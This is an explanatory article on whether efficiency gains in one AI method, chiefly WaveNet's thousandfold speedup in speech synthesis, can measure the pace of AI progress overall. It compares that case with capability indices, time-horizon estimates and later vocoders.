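# Measuring the pace of AI progress from efficiency gains within a single method

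## What an efficiency gain measures and what it is asked to show

In artificial intelligence (AI), an efficiency gain is a fall in the compute, time or money needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers have published such gains for speech synthesizers, image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Some are very large. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its speech generator WaveNet ran 1,000 times faster than it had a year before. People sometimes use such figures as evidence of how fast AI as a whole is advancing. The strength of that evidence depends on what the figure measures and on what "AI as a whole" means.

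To calculate a gain, a researcher picks a threshold, which is the fixed level of performance, and a baseline, which is the earlier system that serves for comparison. The gain is then a ratio:

gain = cost of reaching the threshold with the baseline ÷ cost of reaching it with the new system

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute.

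To measure a quality gain instead, a researcher holds resources fixed and measures how much better the new system performs. Many machine-learning papers report only a better score, without the resources used to reach it. Hernandez and Brown explain that such results are hard to add up because they come in different units and because equal steps in one unit can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts errors about 500-fold, while raising it from 89% to 94%, also five points, cuts them by less than half.

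A ratio of the resources needed to reach a threshold avoids the trouble with units, but it can't be calculated if no earlier system could reach that threshold with a feasible amount of resources. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, acknowledged this limit when it announced their result, and judged that new capabilities generally make up a larger share of conceptual progress than efficiency gains do.

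### Four costs

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model once. Running the trained model, known as inference, takes further operations every time. OpenAI points out that inference makes up most of the total cost of a successful product, because it grows with use while the developer pays for training only once. Hernandez and Brown counted training because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them. Their figure of 44 therefore measures training, while WaveNet's 1,000 measures inference. A developer can trade one for the other by training longer to get a model that needs less compute to run.

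Latency is the time from a request to its finished output. It can fall while the number of operations stays the same, for instance when a chip runs operations in parallel instead of in sequence. Better chips also lower latency, but an operation count is a poor way to predict by how much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's raw speed in operations per second suggests.

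Price reflects all of this as well as the state of the market. In DAWNBench, a public contest that Hernandez and Brown discuss, entrants cut the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. By OpenAI's count, the operations needed for the same accuracy halved only about every 17 months. The drop in price also reflected better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity. Faster output can even cost more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a language model released in November 2026, has a fast mode that gives up to 2.5 times the output speed at double the price, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

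Algorithmic progress is the part of an efficiency gain that comes from better methods, software or data, not from better or more hardware. Forecasters often include it in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. OpenAI compares this to adjusting money for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

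Hernandez and Brown estimate that the effective training compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain in efficiency, the same gain they list for ShuffleNet v2, a 2018 image classifier. But the largest experiments of those years included programs that play Go, so multiplying the two factors is sound only if efficiency rose about as fast in fields such as Go as it did in image classification.

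### Doubling time

Gains over different periods become comparable once they are doubling times, the time in which efficiency doubles and the compute needed for a fixed result halves. If efficiency grows at a constant rate over a period T, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(gain)

WaveNet's 1,000-fold gain in 12 months gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 6.908, or about 1.2 months. The 44-fold gain for image classifiers over seven years gives 84 × 0.693 / 3.784, or 15.4 months, which Hernandez and Brown put at 16. Image classifiers became about 1.7 times more efficient per year. Seven years at WaveNet's pace would multiply efficiency by 10 to the power of 21.

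The formula uses only two points and assumes a smooth exponential between them, so it cannot distinguish a trend from a single jump. Suppose a method improves a thousandfold in one year and then not at all for four. Measuring after the first year gives a doubling time of 1.2 months, and measuring after the fifth gives six months, but neither figure describes the four years without improvement.

### The inference in its strong and weak forms

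The strong form of the inference is that the rate of efficiency gains in one method is the rate of progress in the whole field. For this to be true, the rate has to persist, other methods have to share it, and efficiency gains have to lead to better systems. Doubling times of 1.2 and 16 months in two different methods cannot both be the rate of AI progress, so anyone who argues this way needs a reason to prefer one method over another.

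The weak form is that a fast gain in one method is some evidence of fast progress generally. OpenAI took roughly this position on the 44-fold result. It said it was unclear how far the trend generalizes, suspected that similar rates were more likely on tasks with similar investment and recognized progress, and described its change of mind as "a modest update" towards a future with powerful AI.

A fast gain in one method is stronger evidence of a fast year for the field if the forecaster chose that method before seeing the gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has 100 methods, each with a 3% chance of a thousandfold gain in a slow year and a 10% chance in a fast year. If a forecaster picks one method in advance, a thousandfold gain in it is useful evidence, because it is more than three times as likely in a fast year. But if the forecaster only hears that some method made such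 a gain, that is almost no evidence of a fast year, because the chance of at least one is already 95% in a slow year.

### Two yardsticks for the general rate

Both forms need a measure of the general rate of AI improvement. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's documentation lists 41 benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. It infers which benchmarks are harder from models tested on several of them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, and it advises readers to compare models or slopes and ignore absolute values.

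Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had advanced by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. The trend line had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score was just inside the upper limit. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the record is one data point.

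Small movements in the index can also be unreliable. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By November the model's score was 169, a difference equal to about two and a half months of the trend. Epoch had changed its statistical method in the meantime, but says this moved scores by only about one point on average. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) also raised a problem with how the new method treats perfect scores.

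A single index can also hide differences between fields. In September Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics version of the scale and 164 on its software-engineering version, where an Anthropic model led with 167. Still, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, though from fairly few observations. This gives the weak form some support, but it is limited because these are general-purpose models tested on many tasks, whereas WaveNet performed only one task.

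The other yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large suite of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Growth since 2024 has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, uses far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found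 none of the results useful.

A constant doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for it. In the new estimates, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

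In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to the tasks, which must be clear-cut enough to score automatically. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and finds that from June to October 2026 the horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

Epoch's index and METR's horizon roughly agree. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers. They agree less well about acceleration. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024.

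The pace may have changed again since then. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible, and notes that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

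Neither measure is in the same units as an efficiency gain. Both track what the best models can do as their developers spend more and more compute, while an efficiency gain tracks the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI combined its capability estimates with data on training compute to separate the contribution of software from that of scale. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. By the formula above, that is a doubling time of 4.6 months, nearly four times as long as WaveNet's and less than a third of AlexNet's. This is a statistical estimate for leading models, not a direct measurement, but it is the closest we have to a field-wide rate to compare with a single method's.

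### Why forecasters turn to single methods

Part of the appeal of a single method is that the task stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as models approach the top score and the test stops separating them. Hernandez and Brown note that AI systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 7 years on the photographs of ImageNet and 9 months on GLUE, a language test. An index has to combine such short series, and each link between them requires modeling assumptions. A fixed threshold remains usable after the best systems pass it, so AlexNet's accuracy was as definite a target in 2019 as in 2012.

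The data are public as well. Hernandez and Brown mostly used open-source versions of published networks, trained them with the suggested settings and recorded how much compute each had used when it passed AlexNet. Anyone with the hardware can repeat this. In METR's review of Anthropic, by contrast, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Single-method series also cover long periods, with seven years for the AlexNet comparison against two for Epoch's trend for reasoning models.

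Yet the features that make these cases convenient also make them unusual. Katja Grace surveyed progress in several kinds of algorithm in 2013 and suggested treating her estimates as optimistic. Hernandez and Brown repeat her reasons: problems on which progress is fast attract more attention, problems with good measures probably progress faster than others, and the people who publish the figures may have motives to show progress.

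## WaveNet, 2016 to 2017: a thousandfold speedup in a year

Two of Grace's reasons for caution apply to WaveNet. Listener ratings are a good measure of progress in speech synthesis, and DeepMind had a motive to publish a large number because Google was launching the system in a product. The speedup was still real, and DeepMind's researchers published enough detail to show how they achieved it and roughly how much of it came from doing less arithmetic.

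### One sample at a time

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. WaveNet's first version used 16,000 samples for each second of audio. Most earlier synthesizers avoided modeling individual samples. Concatenative systems join short fragments from a large database of one speaker's recordings. Parametric systems use a statistical model to predict a description of the sound, typically every 5 milliseconds, which a vocoder then turns into a waveform. Parametric voices are easier to modify but often sound muffled.

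A different approach came from van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*: a neural network that generates the samples directly. It is an autoregressive model, which means that it generates its output one element at a time, each depending on those before it. The probability of a whole waveform x is the product of the probabilities of its samples:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

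For each sample, the network calculates a probability for each of 256 possible values, so its output is 8-bit audio. Recordings usually have 16 bits per sample, which would have required the network to output 65,536 probabilities each time.

The network consists mainly of convolutions, layers that compute each output from a few inputs and use the same weights at every position. They are causal, meaning an output never depends on later samples. They are also dilated, meaning they skip over inputs. The first layer combines adjacent values, the second values two apart, the third four apart, and so on up to 512 in the tenth. Ten layers therefore cover 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, whereas without dilation they would cover only 11 samples, less than a millisecond.

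The researchers stacked such blocks to extend the text-to-speech model's range to 240 milliseconds of audio. That was still too short to capture a sentence's intonation, and the network sometimes stressed the wrong word until they gave it pitch values from a separate model.

During training, the network can predict every sample in a recording at once, because the true values of all earlier samples are available as inputs. When it generates new speech, it has to draw each sample and take it as an input before it can draw the next, so it runs 16,000 times for each second of audio. In *WaveNet*, the blog post that introduced the model, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) called this procedure computationally expensive but essential for realistic sound.

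DeepMind measured quality by mean opinion score (MOS), listeners' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how natural speech sounds. Paid native speakers heard 100 sentences that were not in the training data, without knowing which system had produced them, and eight people rated each recording. The researchers discarded about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not used headphones. In US English, WaveNet scored 4.21, compared with 3.86 for Google's concatenative system, 3.67 for its parametric system and 4.55 for a human speaker. WaveNet sounded better than anything Google had in use, but it was far too slow for a product.

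### Caching

An early speedup came from outside DeepMind. In November 2016, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues pointed out in *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm* that the available open-source code for WaveNet repeated most of its work. To produce one sample, a ten-layer block needs one value from the tenth layer, two from the ninth, four from the eighth, and so on down to 512 from the first. The code computed all 1,023 values again for every sample, although it had already computed nearly all of them for earlier samples.

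Paine and colleagues stored the old values instead. Each layer has a queue as long as its dilation. At every step, the network takes the oldest value from each queue, combines it with the newest one, and adds the result to the next layer's queue. It therefore computes one new value per layer, ten in all. The work per sample grows in proportion to the number of layers, L, rather than 2^L.

Generation time fell by less than the amount of arithmetic. Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) measured speedups of up to 21 times for WaveNet in *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*. A graphics processor (GPU) can carry out many operations at once, so in smaller networks the redundant operations had taken up a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic.

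### Parallel WaveNet

Caching removes repeated work, but the network still has to generate samples one at a time. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a second network that generates all the samples at once.

This second network is an inverse autoregressive flow. It starts from random noise, with one number z for each sample of audio, and transforms the noise into speech:

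xₜ = zₜ × s(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) + μ(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

A network much like WaveNet computes s and μ, which scale and shift each noise value. Sample xₜ depends on earlier noise values, not on earlier samples, so the computer can draw all the noise in advance and calculate every sample at once.

The drawback is that the network has to infer from the noise what it would have produced at earlier points, which can take a larger network. Van den Oord and colleagues give the example of the Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the previous two. An autoregressive model needs only the two previous terms to continue the series, while a flow needs input from at least k positions to get k terms right. For speech, the researchers stacked four flows, each after the first taking the previous flow's output in place of noise. The MOS was 4.21 with a single flow and 4.41 with several.

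A flow is also slow to train in the usual way, which is to raise the probability that the model assigns to recorded speech. To calculate that probability, the computer has to recover the noise that would have produced the recording, one value at a time, because it needs z₁ before it can find z₂. WaveNet, by contrast, trains quickly but generates slowly.

Van den Oord and colleagues got around this with distillation, which means training a second model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of a trained model, the teacher. They called their version probability density distillation. Each training step has three parts:

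1. The student receives noise and a description of the text, and generates a waveform in parallel.
2. The teacher, an ordinary trained WaveNet, calculates how probable each sample is given the samples before it. The whole waveform already exists, so the teacher can do this in parallel too.
3. The computer adjusts the student to bring its probability distribution closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

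The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if they are identical:

KL(student || teacher) = cross-entropy(student, teacher) − entropy(student)

The cross-entropy is low when the teacher assigns a high probability to what the student generates. The entropy measures how varied the student's output is, and because the formula subtracts it, more variety lowers the loss. Calculating the entropy takes little computation because each of the student's samples, given the noise before it, follows a logistic distribution, whose entropy is ln s + 2, where s is the total scale after all the flows.

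Earlier distillation methods used only the cross-entropy. With audio, this leads to near-silence, which van den Oord and colleagues explain with the example of white noise. Suppose every sample comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical recording is then a steady hiss, but the most probable recording is silent, because the most probable value of each sample is 0.

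If the student generates noise with standard deviation σ, the cross-entropy per sample, leaving out constants, is σ²/2, which is lowest at σ = 0, where the student generates silence. The KL divergence is σ²/2 − ln σ, which is lowest at σ = 1, where the student's noise matches the teacher's. Real speech models have the same weakness. When the researchers looked for the most probable waveform, they found one that was almost completely silent, even though the model was given the text.

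The entropy term was not enough to produce natural speech, since very quiet audio could satisfy the KL divergence. The researchers added three more losses. The power loss compares the average energy in each frequency band with that of human speech. *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*, DeepMind's blog post on the method (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017), reports that the student whispers without this loss. The perceptual loss penalizes bad pronunciation, using a separate network that recognizes speech sounds. The contrastive loss penalizes waveforms that the teacher rates as probable regardless of the text.

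An ablation, which removes components to measure what each contributes, showed that these losses differ in importance. Listeners preferred a student trained with only the KL and power losses to Google's concatenative system in 60% of comparisons, and preferred the concatenative system in 15%. Adding the perceptual loss changed these figures to 66% and 10%. Adding the contrastive loss as well did not change them further, but it made the speech less noisy.

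All of this made training harder. *FloWaveNet* (2018), which presents another parallel generator, objects that the method needs two stages of training, a good teacher, and the additional losses. It says that with distillation alone, the student is prone to collapse onto one mode of the teacher's distribution. Training also took more compute. DeepMind trained the teacher for a million steps and then the student for another million, and the teacher had to score the student's output at each of the student's steps.

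### The speed test

Van den Oord and colleagues compared the two networks on the same chip, an NVIDIA P100 GPU, generating one piece of audio at a time. The autoregressive WaveNet produced 172 samples a second and the student over 500,000. By then WaveNet used 24,000 samples per second of audio, so the time for one second of audio was

- autoregressive WaveNet: 24,000 ÷ 172 = about 140 seconds
- student: 24,000 ÷ 500,000 = about 0.05 seconds

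The ratio is about 2,900, although the paper claims only "more than 1000×". Neither better chips nor caching contributed to it, because both networks ran on the same chip and the autoregressive network already used the caching method of Paine and colleagues. The test covers only the last stage of speech synthesis, in which the network generates the waveform. Other models had already supplied the pitch and the duration of each sound.

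### How the baseline sets the headline

On 4 October 2017, seven weeks before DeepMind's post on the method, van den Oord and Walters (2017) announced in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that the new model was 1,000 times faster than the original. They reported that it needed 50 milliseconds to create one second of speech, which implies that the original needed 50 seconds.

Their comparison is less controlled than the P100 test. The new model ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the announcement does not specify what the original ran on, so better hardware may account for part of the gain. The output also differs. If the 50 seconds refer to the 2016 version, that model produced 16,000 samples of 8 bits each in that time, while the new model produced 24,000 samples of 16 bits each in 50 milliseconds. The speedup per sample would then be 1,500-fold.

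DeepMind's *WaveNet*, a later page on the project's history, gives a much slower baseline. It says early versions took "hours to generate just one second of audio". If they took only one hour, the new model would be 72,000 times faster. The page also repeats the figure of 1,000, measured from "our research prototype". Both figures can be true if the prototype was already much faster than the earliest versions.

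| Earlier system | Time for one second of audio | Speedup | Doubling time if the gain took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model in the October 2017 announcement | 50 seconds (implied) | 1,000 | 1.2 months |
| Autoregressive WaveNet with caching, on a P100 | about 140 seconds | about 2,900 | 1.0 months |
| "Early versions" on DeepMind's later page | an hour or more | 72,000 or more | 0.7 months or less |

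Caching alone could explain most of the difference between the last two rows. If the P100 network had run 21 times slower without caching, one second of audio would have taken about 49 minutes. This estimate is rough because 21 times was the highest speedup that Ramachandran and colleagues measured, and they used a different GPU and different networks.

The doubling times differ much less than the speedups, but extrapolating from them for another year gives speedups that differ as much as the original ones. WaveNet would become another 1,000 times faster at the first rate and another 72,000 times faster at the last.

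Other baselines would have given a far smaller speedup. Van den Oord and colleagues mention a version of WaveNet with a much smaller network that already generated speech in real time, and the student was only about 20 times faster than that. They had good reason to exclude this version, because its quality was severely degraded and did not reach the threshold. Google's concatenative system is harder to exclude. It was already fast enough for a product, and a customer who switched from it to the new WaveNet got better speech but no reported increase in speed. The thousandfold gain appears only in comparison with a prototype that nobody could have used in a product, and it mostly made a new method fast enough to be practical.

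### Less arithmetic and fuller use of the chip

*Parallel WaveNet* reports the total speedup but not how much each cause contributed. The published sizes of the two networks allow a rough estimate of how much arithmetic the student saves.

The teacher has 30 layers. In each one, a convolution combines three positions with 512 values each and produces 512 outputs. These form two groups of 256, which the network multiplies together to leave 256 values. Two smaller steps then pass those values on to the next layer and to the output. The student's layers have the same structure with 64 values in place of 512, and they lack the step that leads to the output. Counting multiplications per sample of audio:

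- teacher: 30 × (3 × 512 × 512 + 256 × 512 + 256 × 256) = 29.5 million
- student: 60 × (3 × 64 × 64 + 32 × 64) = 0.86 million

The student therefore needs about 34 times less arithmetic. Its number of layers is uncertain, because the paper describes four flows but lists only three sizes (10, 10 and 30 layers). The estimate assumes that the missing size is 10, which makes 60 layers in total. With 50 layers, the ratio is 41. The calculation also leaves out the final output layers and the inputs that carry the text, because the paper does not give their size. A reasonable range is 30 to 40 times.

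The remaining factor of roughly 70 to 100 comes from using the hardware in parallel. For one second of audio, the teacher runs through its 30 layers 24,000 times in a row, which makes 720,000 sequential steps. The student needs about 60 sequential steps, each of which handles all 24,000 samples. By the same estimate, the P100 performed about 10 billion operations a second when it ran the teacher, which left most of the chip idle, and about 860 billion when it ran the student.

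A company that serves many users can also use idle capacity by generating many sentences at once. Ramachandran and colleagues found that caching sped up an image generator most when it produced large batches of images. DeepMind's test used a batch of one. With large batches, the autoregressive WaveNet would still have taken at least 140 seconds to generate each second of audio in a sentence, but the cost per sentence would have fallen. The factor of 2,900 is therefore a gain in latency. The cost savings for a busy service were probably smaller, perhaps closer to the saving in arithmetic.

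The gain from generating samples in parallel was available only once, because a network that already does so has no sequential steps left to remove. Savings in arithmetic can in principle continue, and a factor of 30 to 40 in a year is already remarkable. Image classifiers took seven years to make a similar gain, though theirs was in training compute, which increased for WaveNet.

### The gain in quality

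WaveNet also sounded better in 2017 than in 2016 because van den Oord and colleagues improved the autoregressive model before distilling it. They raised the sampling rate from 16,000 to 24,000 samples per second and the resolution from 8 to 16 bits. To avoid computing 65,536 separate probabilities for each sample, they modeled the distribution as a smooth mixture of ten logistic curves. They also widened the network's convolutions from two inputs to three. The improved model and the student distilled from it both scored 4.41.

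| | 2016 test | 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Audio generated by WaveNet | 16 kHz, 8 bits | 24 kHz, 16 bits |
| Training data | 25 hours | 65 hours |
| MOS, concatenative system | 3.86 | 4.19 |
| MOS, autoregressive WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.41 |
| MOS, distilled WaveNet | none yet | 4.41 |
| WaveNet's lead | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The equal scores matter for the speedup because they are the evidence that both networks reached the same threshold. Their margins of error are 0.07 and 0.08, so the test could have missed a small loss of quality. The researchers found that comparing recordings in pairs reveals small differences more reliably than MOS does, but the paired results they published compare the student with the concatenative system, not with its teacher.

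The rise from 4.21 to 4.41 is harder to interpret. Van den Oord and colleagues attribute it to the higher audio fidelity, but the training data also grew from 25 hours to 65. The older concatenative system gained 0.33 points between the two tests, compared with WaveNet's 0.20. Greater bit depth cannot explain the older system's gain, because DeepMind had already built it from 16-bit recordings in 2016. The higher sampling rate, the additional data, other changes to the system or a different group of listeners may all have contributed, and each could also have raised WaveNet's score.

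Other scores suggest that no single cause is enough. In the 2016 test, reducing human speech from 16 bits to 8 lowered its rating only from 4.55 to 4.46, within the margin of error. In 2017, a voice with just 10 hours of recordings scored 4.47, more than the voice with 65 hours, although it benefited from sharing a network with other speakers.

Scores from the two tests are not exactly comparable. Human speech scored 4.55 in 2016 and 4.667 in the October 2017 announcement. The announcement also gives the new WaveNet 4.347 for what appears to be the same 65-hour voice that scored 4.41 in the paper. WaveNet's lead over the concatenative system shrank by 0.13 points, which is less than the combined margins of error. Measured by listeners' ratings, progress was modest in the year WaveNet became 1,000 times faster, and the concatenative system improved about as much as WaveNet did.

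### How people read the result in 2017

Coverage at the time treated the speedup as product news. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind's 'WaveNet' Synthetic Speech System Is Now 1,000x More Efficient* calculated that the original model had generated 0.02 seconds of speech per second. Its headline described the gain in speed as a gain in efficiency, which the announcement had not claimed and the estimate of the arithmetic does not support. The article predicted that further improvement would just be a matter of fine-tuning the training or adding data and computing power.

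Clark presented the speedup in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, as an example of the hard work of applying a research result to a real problem, and listed Google's TPUs among its components. Neither he nor Tom's Hardware drew a conclusion about the pace of AI as a whole.

Van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind give much of the credit for the year to engineering. They say that two other teams worked to fit the new model into the Google Assistant, and that this took as significant an effort as the research itself. A forecaster who treats the speedup as a typical rate of progress would have to assume that other methods receive a similar investment.

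At the end of *Parallel WaveNet*, the researchers wrote that they believed the same method could achieve "similar speed improvements" in many different domains without a loss of accuracy. Their evidence came from speech, where the method had worked for new speakers and for Japanese as well as English. It was still a conjecture that it would also work for images or text, which other autoregressive models were already generating.

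## Speech synthesis since 2017: what became of the trend

If WaveNet had kept improving at its 2017 rate for one more year, by October 2018 it would have been a million times faster than the original, generating a second of speech in 50 microseconds, or roughly 500 million samples per second. That November, *WaveGlow* (Prenger, Valle and Catanzaro, 2018) compared its own system with others, and the fastest one it listed generated just over 5 million samples per second. That system was ten times as fast as Parallel WaveNet but needed a more detailed description of the sound as input.

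Speech synthesis kept getting faster after 2017, but in jumps. Later work showed that part of the 2017 gain came from slow software in the baseline.

### Better code for the same network

Months before DeepMind announced its speedup, engineers at the Chinese internet company Baidu had worked on the same problem without changing how WaveNet generates speech. *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) used a smaller variant of WaveNet with 40 layers, which needs about 55 billion operations for each second of audio. One core of an ordinary processor can perform about 77 billion per second, so real-time speech was possible only if the program wasted very little of that capacity. At 16,000 samples a second, each layer has about 1.5 microseconds to process each sample.

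The engineers kept the network's weights in the processor's fast cache memory, never computed a value twice, and wrote the matrix multiplications by hand for that type of processor. They report speedups of up to 400 times over the caching code of Paine and colleagues. Their best model still ran at 0.67 times real time, so a second of speech took about 1.5 seconds to generate. A 20-layer model reached 1.2 times real time, but its MOS was 3.35, compared with 3.94 for the best model.

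Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain then did something similar on a GPU (*Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, 2018). A GPU takes about 5 microseconds to start an operation, however small. WaveNet needs at least 60 operations in sequence for each sample, so this overhead alone limits it to about 3,300 samples a second. A standard implementation managed about 170, almost the same as the 172 in DeepMind's 2017 speed test. The researchers rewrote the whole procedure as a single GPU operation that loads the weights once and keeps them on the chip. WaveNet then generated 8,000 samples a second on a P100, the chip DeepMind had used in 2017.

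The 2017 Parallel WaveNet was about 2,900 times faster than WaveNet with standard code, but only about 60 times faster than WaveNet with hand-written code. Better code alone therefore made WaveNet about 47 times faster, without a new network. Hand-written code might have sped up Parallel WaveNet too, though probably much less, because Parallel WaveNet starts far fewer operations for each second of speech.

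### Smaller networks that still work in sequence

Kalchbrenner and colleagues also designed a replacement, WaveRNN, which still generates one sample at a time. It is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of everything so far from one step to the next. A single layer is therefore enough, where WaveNet needs a long stack, and each sample takes 5 sequential matrix multiplications instead of 60. To produce 16-bit audio, the network chooses the upper 8 bits of a sample and then the lower 8, so it needs two sets of 256 probabilities instead of one set of 65,536.

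WaveRNN generated 96,000 samples a second on the P100, four times real time. Its MOS was 4.37, compared with 4.51 for WaveNet, but listeners who compared the two directly had no significant preference. Parallel WaveNet was only about five times faster than WaveRNN on the same chip, and it was harder to train.

For phones, the researchers set the smallest weights to zero during training until about 95% were gone. They found that a large network pruned this way sounds better than a small network with the same number of remaining weights. They estimated from timings of the main operations that the pruned network would run at 1.2 to 1.3 times real time on a Snapdragon 835, a common phone processor. In direct comparisons, listeners rated it worse than the full WaveRNN 273 times and better only 71 times, although its mean opinion score of 4.33 suggests almost no loss of quality.

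Valin and Skoglund (2018), in *LPCNet*, reduced the arithmetic further with a much older technique, linear prediction. A weighted sum of recent samples gives a rough prediction of the next one:

pₜ = a₁sₜ₋₁ + a₂sₜ₋₂ + … + a_M sₜ₋M

The weights a describe the resonance of the vocal tract, and LPCNet computes them from the description of the sound with a short calculation. The network then has to generate only the difference between the prediction and the actual sample, so it can be smaller. LPCNet needs about 2.8 billion operations per second of speech and runs in real time on one core of an iPhone 6.

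Based on the layer sizes given earlier, Parallel WaveNet needs about 41 billion operations for a second of speech, counting both additions and multiplications. LPCNet produces 16,000 samples a second rather than 24,000, but even per sample it needs only about a tenth of the arithmetic. That would be a doubling time of 3.3 months over the 11 months between the two papers, provided LPCNet meets the same quality threshold. Valin and Skoglund's listening tests can't show whether it sounds as good as Parallel WaveNet, because listeners rated versions of the same sentence against each other rather than on the MOS scale, and none of those versions came from Parallel WaveNet.

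### Parallel networks without a teacher

Most later vocoders start from a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each moment in each of about 80 to 100 frequency bands. A separate network produces this chart from text.

WaveGlow, which Prenger and colleagues developed at the chip maker NVIDIA, removed the need for distillation. Like Parallel WaveNet, it turns noise into speech through a series of steps, but each step splits the values into two halves. It leaves the first half, x_a, unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the second:

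new x_b = s(x_a) × x_b + t(x_a)

Because the step leaves x_a unchanged, the computer can use it to recalculate s and t and undo the step for all samples at once. WaveGlow can therefore calculate the probability of a recording quickly, which Parallel WaveNet could not, and so it trains directly on recordings with a single loss. It generated about 520,000 samples a second on a V100, a newer GPU than the P100 on which Parallel WaveNet had reached 500,000. A year after the thousandfold speedup, training had become much simpler, but generation speed was about the same. Prenger and colleagues estimated that fully optimized code could reach about 2 million samples a second.

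The next large gain in speed came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated audio from recordings, and the generator learns to produce audio that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator does not have to calculate probabilities, so it can be small. The generator in *MelGAN* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) has 4.3 million weights, compared with 88 million for WaveGlow. It stretches the mel-spectrogram in four stages to 256 times its length. On one GPU, MelGAN ran 11 times faster than WaveGlow, but its MOS was 3.61, compared with 4.11 for WaveGlow.

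In *HiFi-GAN*, Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) recovered the lost quality mainly by improving the discriminator, which is needed only during training. Speech consists of waves that repeat at many different intervals, so they added five small discriminators, each receiving only every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample. Quality dropped significantly when they removed these discriminators. The generator comes in three versions, of which V1 sounds best and V3 runs fastest.

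*Vocos* (Siuzdak, 2023) saves computation in a different way. Earlier GAN vocoders stretch their input in stages, so their later layers process thousands of positions per second of speech. Vocos works on short frames in every layer, about 94 per second. For each frame, it predicts the strength and phase (position within the wave's cycle) of every frequency, and a standard algorithm, the inverse Fourier transform, converts these into audio samples. Earlier attempts had failed on phase because its value jumps from the end of the cycle back to the start. Vocos avoids the jump by representing phase as a point on a circle. Siuzdak reports that Vocos is more than ten times faster than vocoders that generate the waveform directly.

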